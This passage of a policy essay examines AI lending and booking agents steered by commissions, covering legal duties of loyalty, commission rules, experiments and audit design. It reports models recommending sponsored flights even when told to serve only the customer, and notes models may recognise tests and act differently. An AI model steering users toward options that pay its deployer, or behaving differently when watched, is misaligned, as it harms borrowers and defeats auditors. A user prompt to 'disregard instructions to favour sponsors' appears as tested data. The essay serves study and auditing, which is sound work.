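No published study appears to isolate the duty's effect on what borrowers pay. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing how rates changed for brokers' clients and for people who went directly to a bank, since the duty protects only the first group. They would need to account for changes in who uses a broker.

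### The UK car-finance ruling

British courts have considered whether an intermediary owes customers loyalty without a statute like Australia's. In three cases that reached the UK Supreme Court, car dealers had arranged loans for customers and taken commissions from the lenders. The customers knew little or nothing about the commissions. In October 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the dealers owed the customers loyalty when arranging the loans.

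On August 1, 2025, the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a car dealer who also finds the buyer a loan has not promised to set aside its own obvious commercial interest in the sale. Because the dealers owed the customers no duty of loyalty, the customers could not recover the commissions as bribes.

One customer, Marcus Johnson, won on a different ground. The dealer had received a commission of £1,650.95, equal to 55% of the total cost of the credit, on a loan of about £6,400. Johnson also did not know that the dealer had agreed to give this lender the first chance to make the loan. The court found the relationship between lender and borrower unfair under the Consumer Credit Act 1974 and ordered the lender to pay Johnson the amount of the commission, with interest. That remedy generally does not cover FCA-regulated home mortgages.

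An AI agent on a property portal could resemble the car dealer, since buyers may realise that the portal is selling something. An agent that offers to find the best mortgage for a fee looks more like the broker in *Hurstanger v Wilson* (2007), who charged the borrowers and also took a commission from the lender. The Court of Appeal treated that broker as a fiduciary. Whether an agent's deployer owed a similar duty would therefore depend largely on what it had promised, and it could write terms that promise very little. This supports the case for a statute in Britain as well as the United States.

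### What could go wrong with a duty of loyalty?

A duty of loyalty could end free services that depend on commissions, and the households least able to pay for advice would lose most. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the duties in Warner's bill could push providers toward subscriptions or flat fees. Erickson replies that law firms and doctors could have made the same complaint, yet they work under such duties. This shows that the duty is workable, but lawyers and doctors are expensive, so it doesn't show that services under the duty would be cheap. Australia is a better counterexample, because lenders there still pay most brokers and borrowers can still get advice without a fee.

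Another objection is that a for-profit platform cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) summarises this argument, which comes from the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen. On this view, calling the platform a fiduciary may achieve little except to delay stronger regulation. The legal scholar Andrew Tuch replies that fiduciary law routinely deals with people who owe duties to several parties, and that the argument confuses a company's duties with those of its managers. Tuch's reply shows that the two duties can coexist in law, but it does not remove the $3,000 incentive to breach one of them.

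The standard may also be too vague. The family that wants to borrow $400,000 may need a room for a grandparent and accept a tighter budget to get it. An agent that refused to help would be protecting the family from a choice it had thought through. Erickson argues that a loyal agent should usually warn people and leave the decision to them, but he accepts that deciding which harms to prevent will take careful judgement in each case.

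Owens and Law (2026) argue in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* that if AI systems are too complex for companies to ensure loyalty, that is a reason not to deploy agents rather than a reason not to regulate them. This is too demanding where suitability is a matter of opinion, because honest human advisers would also disagree about the $400,000 loan. The argument is more persuasive about price, since 6.75% is clearly better for the family than 7.25% on the same terms. In addition to the general duty, a law could forbid an agent from recommending a loan if it knows of an identical one at a lower cost.

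The most serious problem is that borrowers will rarely discover a breach. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that private lawsuits would not be enough, because users cannot see the steering and usually lose too little to sue. They want companies to report incidents to the FTC when agents cause financial damage or depart from a user's instructions in harmful ways. Those reports might reveal accidents, but a company that steers borrowers on purpose is unlikely to report itself. Enforcement would have to rely on audits, leaks and investigations.

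### Changing what the deployer earns

Rules on commissions would reduce the incentive to steer borrowers. In the earlier example from Inderst and Ottaviani's model, an extra $3,000 in commission led the adviser to recommend the higher-paying lender when as little as 35% sure that its loan was the better one. Limiting the difference in commission to $1,000 would raise that threshold to 45%, close to the 50% that would apply if commissions were equal.

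A cap on commissions can still leave large differences between them. If the cap is $3,000, one lender can pay the full amount and another nothing. Requiring equal commissions removes those differences, but a regulator has to set the right level. In Robles-Garcia's simulations of the UK market, capping commissions at 0.4% of the loan helped households, while fixing every commission at 0.7% left them worse off. An AI agent may cost less to run than a broker's office, so deployers might accept a lower cap than brokers could.

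Paying the same percentage commission on every loan would still reward larger loans. Owens and Law report a similar incentive in retail, where Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used its AI assistant spent about 35% more than those who didn't. People planning to spend more may be more likely to use the assistant, but if it does encourage spending, a company paid by the size of the purchase benefits.

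A flat fee per loan would remove the deployer's incentive to recommend larger loans, but not its incentive to discourage borrowers from waiting. Lenders could instead pay for each consultation, whatever the outcome, but then the deployer would gain from unnecessary consultations.

If users pay for the agent, the deployer can give up commissions. If one user in ten takes out a mortgage and each mortgage would have earned the deployer $3,000, the deployer would have to charge every user $300 to replace that income. The invented household would recover that fee within three months if the agent found it the 6.75% loan. But it would have to pay before knowing what the agent would find, while a commission-funded agent would charge it nothing. Desai and Riedl cite a report that only 2% of households pay for generative AI subscriptions.

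Yang and Nyarko's experiment gives some idea of what a model could do when it isn't serving a sponsor. They had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In one group, after each pair agreed on a deal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed both sides in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for people without this help.

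The model did not change the price in 73 of the 75 proposals and mostly added terms the pairs had overlooked, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. A mortgage agent similarly needs to be able to ask about things a household has not mentioned, such as how soon it might move. But participants were playing roles, and some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention they received in the interviews. Yang and Nyarko call the model an "information fiduciary" because it kept each side's confidences. Nobody offered its deployer a commission, so the study cannot show whether the model would stay loyal if its deployer profited from disloyalty.

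### Instructions to serve only the customer

Deployers may not be able to make an agent loyal to the customer just by telling it to be. In their flight-booking experiment, Wu and colleagues gave models separate instructions to act only for the customer, only for the company, or for both equally. Most models moved in the direction of the instruction, but many stopped well short of putting the customer first.

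Some models did not respond to the instructions as intended, and Wu and colleagues do not establish why. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under almost every instruction, often in over 90% of trials, even when told to serve only the customer. Without extended reasoning, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it much less often whichever side the instruction favoured.

Maier and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o and found a more orderly pattern.

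| Instruction to GPT-4o | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 45% |
| Serve only the customer | 26% |
| Weigh both sides equally | 35% |
| Serve only the website | 47% |

The customer-only instruction prevented fewer than half of the sponsored recommendations. A regulator that finds such an instruction in a mortgage agent's system prompt should therefore not accept it as proof that the agent acts in the borrower's interest.

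Borrowers would be safer if nothing the model reads showed which lenders pay commissions, or how much. The model could still favour a lender for other reasons, such as a familiar name, but not because of its commission. The deployer would also have to keep commissions from influencing which loans enter the database and in what order.

### What a borrower can ask for

Users can also change an agent's behaviour, and in this experiment they had more success than the deployer. Maier and colleagues added one of four short requests, each of at most 30 tokens (roughly 20 to 25 words), to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models then recommended the sponsored flight.

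| Added to the customer's message | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

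The last request, which combined a table with an instruction to choose by price, worked best, and the result hardly changed when other models judged the replies. The instruction alone worked almost as well on the open models. With GPT-4o, 13% of recommendations were still sponsored when the request included only the instruction, and none were when it also included the table. Adding the table therefore probably helps, but the researchers did not test a table alone.

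"Cheapest" is also easier to define for a flight than for a mortgage, because the loan with the lowest rate may have a high fee or a prepayment penalty. A household that expects to move in five years could ask the agent for a table of every loan it can find, showing the rate, fees, any prepayment penalty and total cost over five years, and then ask it to explain its choice using the table. Nobody appears to have tested this request on a mortgage agent.

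The method can work only if the table includes every option. In the experiment, the model was given both flights, including the cheaper one. If the deployer keeps the 6.75% lender out of the database, even a neutral table will show 7.25% as the lowest rate.

Maier and colleagues see public education as the strongest protection they measured, because teaching people to ask for a table costs far less than retraining every chatbot. But it only helps people who know to ask. A deployer could show the table by default, much as the US safe harbour encourages loan originators to present three options.

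The researchers doubt that any of this would help people in financial distress. Someone who needs rent money tonight is in no position to compare offers, and the harm begins with the recommendation. They did not test the table on their payday-loan users, and a table of two payday lenders would only help someone choose between two expensive loans, when a payment plan with the landlord might be better.

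Deployers can turn down payday lenders as sponsors, and legislators can cap what payday loans cost, so training models to refuse such promotions is not the only control left. Training may still help, since Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the payday lenders in the original study.

### How to audit a lending agent

To test for steering, an auditor should change only who pays. For the invented household, the auditor would offer the agent two identical loans except for the rate, one at 7.25% and one at 6.75%, and shuffle the lenders' names so that a familiar brand does not distort the result. The same household would then ask for advice many times in each of three versions of the test:

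- neither lender pays the deployer
- only the 7.25% lender pays, and pays $3,000
- only the 6.75% lender pays, and pays $3,000

The main result is

steering effect = share of conversations recommending the 7.25% loan when its lender pays − share recommending it when neither lender pays

If payments raise the share of conversations in which the agent recommends the expensive loan from 5% to 25%, a test with about 50 conversations with payments and 50 without would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, the test would need about 435 of each. Either test could take less than a day. Searching loan records for harm would take far longer.

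The version without payments is essential because the size of the commission made little consistent difference in the flight experiments. An auditor who compared only a small commission with a large one could wrongly conclude that payment had no influence.

The deployer's whole system has to respond to each version as it would to a real contract. If a payment normally adds a lender to the system prompt or moves it up the list, the payment must do the same in the test. Otherwise the auditor would be testing only the language model, not the service borrowers use.

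This comparison measures steering only between loans in the agent's database. To find out what the deployer has left out, the auditor would compare the agent's best offer with the best one available elsewhere on the same day. To test suitability, the auditor could send in two families that differ only in how long they plan to stay in the home, and check whether the agent asks about this before recommending points. The auditor could also make the household appear wealthier, or have it ask "Is there anything cheaper?" after the first answer.

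Only the deployer, or a regulator with legal powers, can change the commissions, but an outside tester can still pose as a customer. Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, already does this. Hand writes in *Test AI, Against What?* that the organisation's testers open real accounts, move small amounts of money and hide from the company which accounts are theirs. Secrecy matters more when testing AI than when testing cars, because language models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Auditors could therefore combine controlled tests inside the company with secret tests outside it, and investigate if the results differed.

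Consumer Reports' *Consumer Finance AI Standard* sets out nine principles to test AI financial products against, each with criteria and evaluation procedures that a regulator, bank or laboratory can use. One principle, a duty of loyalty, requires a product to make the consumer's financial interests its primary objective. The criteria in Consumer Reports' *Duty of Loyalty* include a clear written commitment to users' financial well-being and regular measurement of it. Both are useful, but a survey of well-being would probably not detect an extra $101 a month on a mortgage, whereas the paired test would.

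Another principle, the "duty of vigor", requires a product to tell people about rights and options they may not know to ask for. If an AI agent had advised Araba Armstrong, the borrower in the Zillow complaint, it would have had to mention, under this principle, the first-time buyer programmes that she says her human agent left out. An auditor could test this by sending in a household that qualifies for such a programme but doesn't mention it.

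The standard is voluntary, so a deployer that fails can ignore the result unless customers or regulators care. Warner's June draft would give audits some legal weight. An agent certified by a recognised independent body would be presumed to meet its duties, though the FTC could rebut that presumption with evidence. The certifier could not earn most of its revenue from any single agent provider or large platform, but it could still earn a third from each of three providers, which would give it a financial reason to overlook steering.
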